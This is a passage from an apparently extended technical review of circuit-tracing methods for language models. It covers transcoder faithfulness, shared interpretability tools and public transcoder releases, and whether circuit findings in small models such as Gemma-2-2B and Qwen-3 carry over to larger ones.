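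The researchers trained a CLT and a PLT on all 16 possible inputs. Both reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. The PLT's second layer read the four intermediate values, as the network's own second layer does. With enough pressure toward sparsity, the CLT used no second-layer features at all. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The CLT's graph would show the inputs causing the answer in one step, although the network can't produce the answer when the link between its two layers is cut.

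A CLT can do this because a feature can write to every later layer, and training penalizes this less than using a separate feature for each layer. The sparsity penalty usually depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes to four layers with vectors of length 1, the concatenated vector has length √4 = 2. Four separate features, one per layer, would have lengths that sum to 4. Training therefore favors early features that replace later ones.

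Evidence from real models fits this explanation. In a CLT for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while PLTs trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions in the CLT graphs came from the first two layers, but in the PLT graphs they built up steadily.

The team also traced how Gemma continues the MIT software license, where "sell" follows "sublicense, and/or". The PLT graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 others. Reversing them made the model write "selling". The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT graph, which suggested that Gemma had simply memorized the text.

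In the comments, one reader asked for tests on inputs other than +1 and −1, arguing that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on unfamiliar data. The researchers liked the idea but answered that two different mechanisms can agree on every input. Another reader argued that a single layer could compute the function faithfully, and that the license case shows only one missing feature. The researchers replied that the network they built uses two steps, even if other mechanisms could compute the same function, and that they were preparing more cases.

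One commenter had already tried a version of the favored remedy, which is to penalize each layer's decoder vector separately, and found that on Qwen 3 it made little difference to how the active features were spread across layers. Either the remedy needs more work or the penalty is not the whole explanation.

The researchers concede that Gemma might really have memorized the license, in which case the CLT is right and the PLT's intermediate steps aren't real. Only the hand-built network has a known answer, but it shows that perfect reconstruction, even at every layer, doesn't prove that a CLT's steps are the right ones. It also makes the shorter graphs of CLTs less of an advantage. When a CLT reduces seven "Copenhagen" steps to one, a researcher should cut the connection between the layers in the original model and see whether the behavior survives. If it does, the layers were probably reinforcing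 one feature, and the single step is a fair summary of them.

### Are planted circuits too tidy?

The main objection to all these tests is that real circuits are messier. A trained language model uses shared parts to perform thousands of tasks, and its circuits have backups, exceptions and interference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a common worry that results on synthetic models may not transfer to naturally trained ones.

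Gupta and colleagues reply that an easy test is still useful, because a method that can't recover a circuit in a tiny model with one task won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models.

Failing an easy test is much stronger evidence against a tracing method than passing is for it. As an invented example, suppose a method has a 50% chance of being sound, and that sound methods pass the test 95% of the time and unsound ones 60% of the time. A pass raises the chance that the method is sound only to 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%.

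But this holds only if the test is easier in every way that matters to the method. Suppose an oddity of the planted model makes sound methods fail 30% of the time. A failure then lowers the chance that the method is sound only to 43%. InterpBench's tiny gradients may be such an oddity, since they handicap some methods for a reason that may not apply to ordinary models. The XOR network is odd in another way, because it has only 16 possible inputs and a small lookup table can cover them all. The researchers acknowledge that such shortcuts may be impossible when the inputs are more varied.

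A failure is therefore most informative when researchers can explain it and find signs of the same cause in a trained model. The CLT result meets this standard better than a low benchmark score would, because the team predicted crowded early layers from their explanation and then found them in GPT-2. Whether a test on a small model predicts anything about a much larger one is a separate question.

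### Do outsiders make better testers?

People who did not invent a tracing method seem like the natural choice to test it. Its inventors choose the examples they publish, know which settings work, and have a reputation to protect. Testing also takes little computing power.

The record supports the part about cost more than the part about independence, because companies have found faults in their own methods and in each other's. Olah's note on unfaithful transcoders came from Anthropic, a little over four months after the company published its circuit tracing method. The critic of OpenAI's weight-sparse circuits was in a fellowship program run by Anthropic and had mentors there. Anthropic's Joshua Batson gave feedback on the XOR network study.

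Independence matters more for a favorable verdict on a method than for a counterexample. Anyone can check the arithmetic of the XOR network, but nobody can see the tests that a method's inventor ran and left out. Outsiders have incentives too, since a paper showing that a well-known method fails attracts more attention than one that confirms it. Fixing the criteria in advance, as the screening of the AuditBench models did, helps reduce both kinds of bias.

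Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because, when a method fails in their tests, its inventors can blame the outsider's training of the transcoder. Goodfire's CLT had a top-token match of 59%, in line with Anthropic's published results, so this objection is harder to make against Goodfire than against a doctoral student with a poorly tuned CLT. Outsiders can best guard against it by testing transcoders that the inventors or another experienced team trained and released, and by running the same test on several of them.

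## Building shared tools and trained transcoders

Many of the outside studies described so far used transcoders that someone else had trained. A trained transcoder is close to what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves no less of it for others and nobody can be shut out, though only once its maker has put the file online under a free license.

Universities, like markets, tend to produce too few public goods. Suppose ten groups want to trace circuits in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and each would use up to 600 H100-hours to get a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for it. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one takes about 3,844 H100-hours. The ten groups together would be willing to use 6,000 hours, but none will train the CLT alone, so each waits for another to do it. Academic credit probably makes this worse, because researchers can publish a new library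 at a conference but not the two years of bug fixes that keep it working.

Researchers who lack shared transcoders have to train their own, which can limit how much of a model they analyze. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) studied Llama-2-7B with transcoders its researchers had trained themselves, and memory limits kept the main analysis to the first six of 32 layers. They later covered every layer, but with only 4,096 features per layer, no more than the number of dimensions in the model's vectors. In the first layer, 99.29% of the features were dead until the researchers removed the sparsity penalty.

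### The software

The most widely used library, circuit-tracer, came out of a program in which Anthropic's staff mentor outside researchers. Michael Hanna of the University of Amsterdam and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research connected it to its website, Neuronpedia. Anthropic announced the release on May 29, 2025.

Hanna and colleagues divide the work into training transcoders, finding a circuit, viewing it and testing it by intervention. They found many libraries for the first step but only one that could find feature circuits, so circuit-tracer covers the last three. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself, so the software keeps their decoders on disk and loads them as needed. This made it possible to trace models of up to 14 billion parameters on a single GPU, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source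 work. Long prompts still take a lot of memory, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traced only the 7,500 most influential features.

EleutherAI wrote a separate library, Attribute, which also supports CLTs, and released a training library, clt-training. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes clt-training as optimized for people with few GPUs.

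CLT-Forge, released in March 2026, covers the whole process from training to viewing, but uses circuit-tracer to calculate the graphs. Draye and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Its CLTs explained about 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLPs' output and had replacement scores of about 0.8, in line with earlier CLTs. The compression that makes its recordings small enough to store introduces a 12.5% error into the recorded activity.

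Draye and colleagues cite four other open libraries for training CLTs, including EleutherAI's. Several overlapping and incomplete libraries therefore exist, although the theory of public goods predicts too little software. Credit may also explain this duplication, since a researcher can publish a new library more easily than an improvement to someone else's.

### Which models have transcoders

Trained transcoders are harder to duplicate than code. The table lists the main public sets.

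| Model | Type | Trained by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | PLT | Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope) |
| Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | Anthropic Fellows |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | PLT | Anthropic Fellows |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PLT | Meta |
| GPT-OSS 20B | CLT | Hosted with the Fellows' CLTs |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | PLT at all sizes, CLT up to 1B | Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope 2) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | PLT, plus a replacement for attention | OpenMOSS, Fudan University |

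The largest open model with a full public set of transcoders in late 2026 appears to be Gemma 3 27B. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports CLTs for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but they don't seem to be public. They would be hard to share anyway because of their size. If the 65,536 features the paper reports are per layer, a full CLT would have about 1.7 trillion decoder parameters and take up 3.5 TB.

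*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the release that covers Gemma 3. Google trained the transcoders on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data, which outsiders could not have done themselves. For the chat versions, the team continued training on Gemma's replies to prompts from public datasets. It also released several copies of some transcoders, each trained from a different random start, so anyone can check whether a feature appears in more than one copy.

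Using the 27B set still takes a lot of memory. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers. With 262,144 features per layer, its PLTs have about 175 billion parameters, or 350 GB at two bytes each. With 16,384 features per layer, they have about 11 billion, or 22 GB. The model itself takes another 54 GB, so even these narrower PLTs need a chip with 80 GB of memory. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests the narrow transcoders for circuit work on the bigger models, though the wide ones give a richer analysis.

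### From prompt to intervention on a free GPU

A student with a Google account can trace Gemma-2-2B on Colab's free GPU. The student loads the model and Google's transcoders with one command, then enters a prompt such as "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays". The software traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer account for 95% of the probability. It then prunes the graph and opens it in a browser. Clicking a feature shows the passages that activate it most and the tokens it promotes. The student can also pin the important features and group those with similar roles.

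Hanna and colleagues worked through this example and found one group of features for basketball and another, of 13 features in layers 17 to 25, for Spanish or other non-English text. To test the second group, they set its features to −2 times their original values while the model continued the sentence. Gemma then wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics" instead of "baloncesto en la NBA". To make each change, the user gives the software a layer, a token position, a feature number and a new value.

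So these features respond to the language of the prompt and also affect the language of the answer. One sampled sentence is weak evidence, though, so the student should repeat the test on other prompts and try random features from the same layers, as Birardi and Paulo did.

Neuronpedia offers much the same without any code. A user types a prompt, and a graph appears within seconds. Lin describes turning down two groups in the Dallas graph, one at a time. With the "capital" group turned down, Gemma answered "Texas", and with the "Texas" group turned down, it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Neuronpedia also lets users switch between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Gemma, which makes it easy to check whether a CLT has skipped a step.

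The website's usage figures suggest a burst of curiosity followed by steadier use. Users had made almost 5,000 graphs by June 13, 2025, about two weeks after the launch (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). In August, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues gave the total as over 7,000. That works out at more than 300 graphs a day at first and about 40 a day over the next eight weeks. Neuronpedia does not seem to have published a newer count. These figures exclude graphs that researchers make on their own machines, which probably include most of the serious work.

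People using a website share its limited GPU time, so one person's graph delays another's, which doesn't happen with downloaded files. Neuronpedia therefore limited prompts to 64 tokens when it added the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 in August 2025.

### Running large models on someone else's computers

Llama 3.3 70B takes about 140 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, so just loading it requires two H100s. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), whose team includes David Bau, runs large open models on its own servers for outside researchers. Its library, nnsight, lets a researcher write code that reads or overwrites a model's activity at a chosen layer, then send that code to the server that holds the model.

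Circuit tracing has been slower to benefit. Since January 2026, circuit-tracer has been able to use nnsight to trace any model in Transformers, the standard library for open models, once the user supplies a short description of the model's parts (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). But in November 2025, when Hanna and colleagues published their paper, running the traces on NDIF's servers was still only a plan. According to circuit-tracer's PyPI page, which credits Hanna and colleagues, the nnsight option is still experimental, runs more slowly and uses more memory.

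A finished connection would help most where transcoders exist but the user's GPU is too small, as with Gemma 3 27B. It would only save users from running the model themselves, so someone would still have to train transcoders for models that lack them. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best-known public release is a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire trained on layer 50, and a graph needs more than one layer. A remote service for open models also wouldn't give researchers access to models whose weights are secret.

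### Is tooling really an academic strength?

Outside researchers often say they can contribute tools without access to production models, but the history of these tools only partly supports this. Anthropic invented the method, and its staff mentored the people who wrote the main library. Google trained the biggest set of transcoders. Neuronpedia is independent, but its home page lists Anthropic among its funders, alongside philanthropic organizations. The transcoders in the last row of the table are the only ones there from a university group.

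Universities and non-profits have done better at supplying what the companies left out. CLT-Forge, for example, provides public training code written with money from the German government and several philanthropies. NDIF's nnsight now runs several of the models on Neuronpedia.

OpenMOSS, the Fudan group, worked on the problem of frozen attention patterns, which make some graphs useless. Anthropic had published a way to trace attention, but according to Lindsey and colleagues, nobody had reproduced it on an open model as of August 2025. OpenMOSS trained sparse replacements for both attention and the MLPs. Its graphs have extra nodes for attention and list which pairs of features made the model attend from one position to another. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that anyone could generate these graphs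 for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia.

This fits comparative advantage better than a general claim about tools does. Training transcoders for a whole family of models takes compute and private data, which are easier for Google to get than for anyone else. Working out how to trace attention in a 1.7-billion-parameter model mostly takes researchers' time.

That time is also getting easier to replace. Lin and colleagues write that building an interpretability tool with frontier AI models often takes just a few dollars and a good prompt. One project they feature gives a coding agent a published paper and asks it to try to replicate the results on open models. If almost anyone can build a tool in an afternoon, another graph viewer adds little, and the scarce contribution is knowing which tools give correct results. Neuronpedia attached a warning to its own release of OpenAI's weight-sparse model because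 nobody had fully validated the work. A university group that tested such releases and published the failures would save other users a lot of trouble.

### Who keeps the tools working?

A shared tool needs someone to answer questions, fix bugs and add new models. In June 2025, Lin apologized for a backlog of unreviewed code that volunteers had sent to Neuronpedia. Hanna led the circuit-tracer updates that the site announced in January and April 2026, so circuit-tracer's development depends heavily on one person.

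It is not obvious which repository is the main one for circuit-tracer. The 2025 paper gives one address for the code, and the suggested citation on the PyPI page gives another. The package on that page, version 0.5.0, was built from a third copy, which belongs to a user called Caerii. That copy may be fine, but two researchers who both say they used circuit-tracer may have run different code. A paper should therefore give the version and source of the code it used.

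Transcoders go out of date faster than code because each set works for only one model. By November 2026, Neuronpedia hosted Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, but the sets it listed under those names were sparse autoencoders by David Chanin of Decode Research, not transcoders. Outsiders who want to trace a newer model may have to wait for Google to release transcoders or train their own.

Researchers who depend on one supplier also share any flaws in its transcoders, such as the near-copies of single neurons that *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found in Google's set for Gemma 3 27B. If ten groups trace that model with the same transcoders, their agreement is weak evidence that the graphs are right. A second set, trained independently on one mid-sized model, would be more useful than another set for a model nobody uses.

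### Tools for methods the labs now prefer

Google may not supply another set. When it announced Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, it said it had "deprioritized fundamental research" on tools like sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's releases for open models have changed too. The last headline about circuit tracing on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, dates from April 2026. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) followed in May and the Jacobian lens in July. The J++ lens, Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version of the Jacobian lens, came out in October with code, trained lenses and a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B.

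These newer tools extend to larger models. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers NLAs for a 70-billion-parameter Llama as well as for Gemma 27B. One reason is that each NLA covers a single layer, layer 53 in Llama and layer 41 in Gemma. A lens covers every layer but has only one matrix per layer, so it is much smaller than a set of transcoders. For a model the shape of Gemma 3 27B, it would have about 1.8 billion parameters, around 1% as many as the wide transcoders.

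A group that spends the next two years improving CLT software could end up maintaining a standard that no company uses. Popular tools make this more likely, because once students can get a transcoder graph in seconds and reviewers expect one, a better method without a website will have trouble attracting users.

The newer tools, however, do a different job from attribution graphs, because neither an NLA nor a lens maps which feature caused which. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues include attribution graphs among the independent methods they used to check their NLA findings about Claude. These checks are needed because an NLA's output can contain false statements, for example that a text names a particular king when it mentions only the dynasty. Researchers who study open models with the released NLAs will need such checks too, and will have to get the graphs from public software.

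The safest tools to build are those that don't depend on transcoders. Neuronpedia accepts graphs from any software that follows its published file format, and it now hosts the lenses and NLAs alongside its older tools. Code for changing a model's activity works whether the direction to change came from a transcoder, a lens or a single neuron. Hanna and colleagues designed circuit-tracer so that researchers could add new kinds of sparse dictionary and compare the graphs, and they list tracing through MLP neurons as a possible addition. This would let people trace a new open model on the day of its release, without waiting for anyone to train transcoders.

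## When a finding on a small model holds for a large one

Whether a finding from Gemma-2-2B holds for a model hundreds of times larger depends on the claim. The claim may be that a tracing method works, that a mechanism can exist in a language model, that the mechanism is common across models, or that a model lacks it. Each claim needs different evidence, and claims of absence are the hardest to extend to larger models.

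### Four kinds of claim

Claims about methods extend fairly well to larger models if the method has passed tests with known answers and works for a reason that doesn't depend on size. Even then, researchers should repeat the tests on the larger model, because a method can run there without problems and still give only a partial explanation. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) applied existing techniques to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to find out how it picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The techniques identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs that mattered. Some heads seemed to represent "the Nth item in a list". But on a wider range of prompts, including some that replaced the usual letters with random labels, that description explained only part of what the heads did.

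One model is enough to show that a mechanism can exist, if interventions on the original model confirm it. Gemma-2-2B gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas, which shows that ordinary training can produce a two-step lookup. A larger model may have memorized the link from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step lookup is only a hypothesis there. Haiku does use the Texas step, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* cites the resemblance as evidence that circuits can generalize across sizes and families. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers traced the example in Haiku first and then looked for it in Gemma.

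Researchers need to test a varied sample of models before claiming that a mechanism is common, and the results of such tests conflict. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual attention heads changed roles during training, and larger models used more components. But the algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of working out who received a gift, stayed much the same throughout training and across model sizes.

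All those models belong to one family. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. All three gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on nearly every IOI prompt. Xu then ablated groups of attention heads, chosen by where they attend. Pythia's accuracy fell most, by 82 percentage points, without the heads that attend to the previous token. OLMo's fell most without the heads that attend to the giver's name (32 points), and OLMoE's without those that attend to the recipient's name (18 points).

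Xu reports that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model had the same main group of heads with a similar effect. That count exaggerates the disagreement between models, since nobody would expect different tasks to share a circuit, but the three models differ even on the same task, IOI. Xu had only one trained copy of each model, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training. For now, it is safer to claim that an algorithm often recurs within a model family. Researchers should trace the circuit again for a model from another family.

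When researchers find no sign of a mechanism in a model, they may have missed it. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* traced how Qwen-3 models manage a store of facts about a user. In the 0.6B model, switching off the ten main features clearly changed the output when the model chose whether to add, update or delete a fact. For extracting facts from a conversation and answering questions from stored facts, the same test found no detectable effect until the 4B model. The effects appeared in the same order in Gemma 3, at 1B and 4B.

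The 0.6B model still answered 34% of the questions correctly, so some mechanism inside it produced those answers. The paper defines "no detectable signal" narrowly, as no causal contribution through the MLP features it traced while attention was frozen. The mechanism could lie in the attention patterns, in the part of the MLPs that the transcoders missed, or in more than ten features.

Even a correct finding that a small model lacks a mechanism generalizes poorly to larger models, because they can do things that small ones can't, and new abilities may need new mechanisms. Finding a mechanism in one model shows that it is possible, whatever other models contain, but a single model with the mechanism disproves a general claim that models lack it.

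### What makes two circuits the same?

Some of the conflict over common mechanisms comes from different ideas of what counts as the same circuit. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, approaches this as a cognitive scientist would. A psychologist studies a sample of people to learn about a population. An interpretability researcher studies a few trained models, each the product of an architecture, a set of starting parameters and a body of training data, and hopes to learn about others. Trott proposes five axes along which a finding might carry over:

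| Axis | Two circuits correspond if |
|---|---|
| Functional | they do the same job |
| Developmental | they form at a similar point in training |
| Positional | they sit at a similar depth in the model, in absolute or relative terms |
| Relational | their parts interact with other components in similar ways |
| Configurational | they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

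Trott considers a shared function the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and matches on the other axes make the case more convincing. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed it last time, match on every axis except the configurational one.

Results that look contradictory can both be right if they answer different questions. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared how models represent computer code, and examined which concepts they share separately from where those concepts are located. The layers that handle code structure came early in a DeepSeek model and late in a Qwen one. A researcher who asked only whether the two models had "the same circuit" would have combined the two questions into one.

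Trott tested the framework on a deliberately easy case, attention heads that attend to the token just before the current one. The Pythia project has released nine versions of several of its models, each trained from a different random seed. Trott took the versions with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters at 16 points in training, gave them ten English stories, and scored each head h on each sentence of n tokens:

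R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ A_h(i, i−1), summed from i = 2 to n

A_h(i, i−1) is the share of head h's attention from token i that goes to the token before it. A head that attended only to the preceding token would score 1.

Strong previous-token heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and one curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the top head's score. Training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores.

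The heads' location was much less regular. In the 14-million-parameter model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and across model sizes they tended only weakly toward the middle layers. Researchers therefore have little reason to expect a circuit found in layer 14 of one model to appear in the matching layer of another.

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. Trott also identified the heads by where they attend, without testing what they do, and acknowledges this limitation. It matters because Xu found heads in Pythia 1B that attend to the right name in IOI prompts, as heads in the textbook circuit do, but removing them raised accuracy by 7 points.

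Trott considers the objection that few models come with several random seeds or training checkpoints, so hardly anyone can study generalizability properly. Trott replies that the problem is even worse, because companies and researchers build models for their own purposes, so the existing models are not a representative sample of possible ones. But the question is still important even though it is hard to study. Researchers can use Pythia and OLMo 2, and they don't need checkpoints to study where circuits sit or how they connect. Trott would also like more open models trained under controlled conditions. This is a fair answer for basic science, but it leaves a large gap for anyone worried about production models, since the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters.

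Trott argues that even if automated tools soon find the circuits in each new model, researchers would still need a theory to describe how the results differ. This answers another objection, that such tools will make generalizing unnecessary. More practically, outside researchers need to generalize because they can't run the tools on Claude.

### Planning in five sizes of Qwen

Anthropic's report that Haiku plans its rhymes relied on evidence from one closed model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen (April 2026), examines at what size planning appears in Qwen-3, an open family of models. Hanna and Ameisen traced five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with per-layer transcoders.

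Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if it meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word more than one token later. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write a lead-up that suits the word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an early "Austin" representation might meet the first condition, but it would probably fail the second because the model would have written "is" anyway. Earlier studies often counted it as planning if a classifier could predict later words from the model's activity. Hanna and Ameisen object that a classifier could also predict the later output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, which needs no plan.

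The simplest task has prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should complete with "an accountant". The choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun the model hasn't written yet. In another task, the model has to work out how many animals are left after some go away, and choose "is" or "are" before it gives the number. All the models did well on "a" and "are", the more common answers, so the informative cases are "an" and "is".

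| Qwen-3 size | Writes "an" when needed | Writes "is" when needed | Planning features on "an" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never | Rarely or never | Very few |
| 4B | Sometimes | Just under half the time | Many when right, far fewer when wrong |
| 8B | More often than 4B | Always | Many when right, far fewer when wrong |
| 14B | Over 80% of the time | Always | Many in both cases |

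The small models could do the subtraction, but they failed because they did not use the answer to choose the verb. Given the wrong verb, they still produced the right number, writing things like "there are 1 dog". A third task, choosing between "el" and "la" in Spanish, was less successful. No model chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and the researchers found few planning features.

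To test whether the features mattered, they took prompts that a model had answered correctly and set its planning features, such as those for "accountant", to zero. The correct article became less likely on the "an" prompts. On prompts the model had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, and "an" became much more likely. This worked in the 4B and 8B models too, which suggests they have an early form of the mechanism. It made almost no difference on "a" prompts, presumably because "a" is the default. Boosting random features didn't help.

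A simpler possible explanation was that the "accountant" feature promotes the word "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again while holding all the others fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of it normally passes through other features, probably the ones for "say a" or "say an".

The results on rhyming couplets were less impressive. The researchers gave the models 985 first lines and traced the rhymes that worked. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. In the larger models, features for the approaching end of the second line made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve its sound. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another sound, the 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows forward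 planning.

Backward planning also requires the model to write the rest of the line so that it leads up to the rhyme. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from second lines written with and without the change, and asked the altered model to finish them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from both, so the lines written with the change did not lead up to it any better. The researchers found only hints of shorter plans, such as a "night" feature that led the 14B model to write "in the night". When they used such features to steer ordinary prose, at most 10% of the model's outputs were coherent, contained the intended word and led up to it properly.

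The study shows outside researchers the risk of tracing only very small models, but also that they don't need a production model to discover it. A group that had traced only the 0.6B and 1.7B models would have found almost no planning features and no correct use of "an". It might have reported that language models don't plan even one word ahead, which is false of the 14B model on the same prompts. The study's experiments take about a day on a single H200. Because they covered a series of sizes, they also revealed planning features in the 4B and 8B models, before the behavior became reliable, which a study of the 14B model alone would have missed.

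### The same question without transcoders

The smallest models may plan more than this study suggests. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without using transcoders. For pairs of rhymes such as "-ing" and "-ight", they averaged a model's activity at the end of 85 first lines with each rhyme and took the difference. They then added 1.5 times that difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced correct rhymes.

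To test backward planning, researchers deleted the whole first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Only the remaining words of the second line could point to a rhyme. Every model supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, though the smaller ones did so less often.

Two differences between the tests may explain why this seems to contradict the couplet result. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt, where it may have masked weaker cues in the second. They also changed only transcoder features that passed a filter for rhyme sounds, which they acknowledge misses many. An average difference in activity includes whatever the transcoders or the filter left out. Either group could find out which explanation is right by applying the deletion test to couplets steered with transcoder features.

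Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions, for instance from "an eye" to "a heart", and the article changed in all 23 models. This is weaker evidence of planning because every pair contrasted a noun that takes "a" with one that takes "an", so the added activity may have promoted the article directly. Hanna and Ameisen's experiment with fixed features was designed to test that explanation.

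Both studies found that planning gets stronger as models get larger. They differ on whether small models plan weakly or not at all, because they used different methods.

### Why small models looked less exciting

Size, ability or transcoder quality could explain why Lindsey and colleagues found small models less "exciting" than Haiku. Comparing Gemma-2-2B with Haiku can't separate these causes, partly because Haiku's transcoder had about 70 times as many features as a Gemma transcoder set with 16,384 features per layer.

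The Qwen study is more informative because every model had the same number of features per layer, 163,840. The 14B model's vectors have five times as many dimensions as the 0.6B model's, so it had fewer features per dimension. Planning was still easier to find in the 14B model, whereas a shortage of features should have made it harder to find. Transcoder quality therefore probably doesn't explain the upward trend, though it could still hide planning at every size.

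Using the same settings at every size can also make an effect look weaker in a large model than it is. In the memory study's 4B model, switching off the ten main features for extracting facts lowered the probability of the model's answer by 0.697 more than switching off random features did. In the 8B model, the difference was only 0.224. With 100 features, it rose to 0.358 in the 8B model and barely changed in the 4B model. The paper concludes that larger models spread the work over more features. That explains part of the gap between the models, but even with 100 features the effect in the 8B model was only about half that in the 4B model.

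Size is probably not the direct cause either. Maar and colleagues found that models finetuned to follow instructions generally planned better than untuned versions of the same size. In Qwen-3, the tuned models were much better at choosing "is" but slightly worse at choosing "an". The small models most likely showed little planning because they had learned less, due to both their size and their training, and because imperfect transcoders failed to capture some of what they had learned.

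Architecture may matter as well. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, in which groups of attention heads share some of their parts. On facts known to all the models in a family, removing 80% of a Pythia model's accuracy took ablating 50 to 135 heads. In Qwen2.5, ablating one head was enough, although for the smallest model the paper's text gives eight and its results table gives one. If this is right, a large model of the newer design could be easier to trace than a small one of the older design.

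But ablating a shared part disables several heads at once, so the counts aren't equivalent. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the crucial head was in the first layer, where Xu found that removing random heads can also do severe damage, so some of the apparent concentration may just be general damage to the model. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and in other ways.

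### Designing a study across sizes

A good series of models stays within one family, with the tools adjusted at each size, as in comparisons of transcoder designs. It should include more than one small model, because the smallest is often an outlier. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, word frequency significantly affected accuracy only in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The larger Pythia models were at least 92.9% accurate whatever the word.

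Researchers should also trace the largest model last, after writing down what they expect to find based on the smaller ones. Its results can then test the trend because they weren't used to identify it. Repeating the series in a second model family, as the memory study did with Gemma, helps show whether the trend is specific to the first.

A group can sometimes compare its trend with a company's published results. Anthropic found that larger models share more circuitry between languages, and that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. If the proportion also rises from Qwen-3 0.6B to 14B, outside researchers will have measured a trend known to hold in at least one production model.

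### From 14 billion parameters to a trillion

Suppose a group finds a circuit in models with 1, 4 and 14 billion parameters and predicts that a model with a trillion parameters has it too. The largest model they studied is 14 times the size of the smallest, but the trillion-parameter model is about 71 times the size of the largest.

The trend alone is weak evidence about a much larger model. In an invented example, removing the circuit lowers the probability of the right answer by 0.60 in the 1B model, 0.54 in the 4B and 0.48 in the 14B. A straight line fitted against the logarithm of model size predicts a drop of 0.29 at a trillion parameters. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the 95% range for that prediction runs from about zero to 0.59, so the circuit could have no effect or nearly the same effect as in the 1B model. Real trends also need not be straight. In the memory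 study, the effect for extracting facts fell from 0.697 at 4B to 0.224 at 8B, then rose to 0.351 at 14B.

Even the size of the larger model depends on which parameters are counted. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. By the second count, it is little more than twice the size of the 14B model. Kimi K2 is also a mixture-of-experts model, and such models may work differently from dense ones. OLMoE, another mixture-of-experts model, relied mainly on previous-token heads in three of Xu's four tasks, a pattern that neither of the other models showed.

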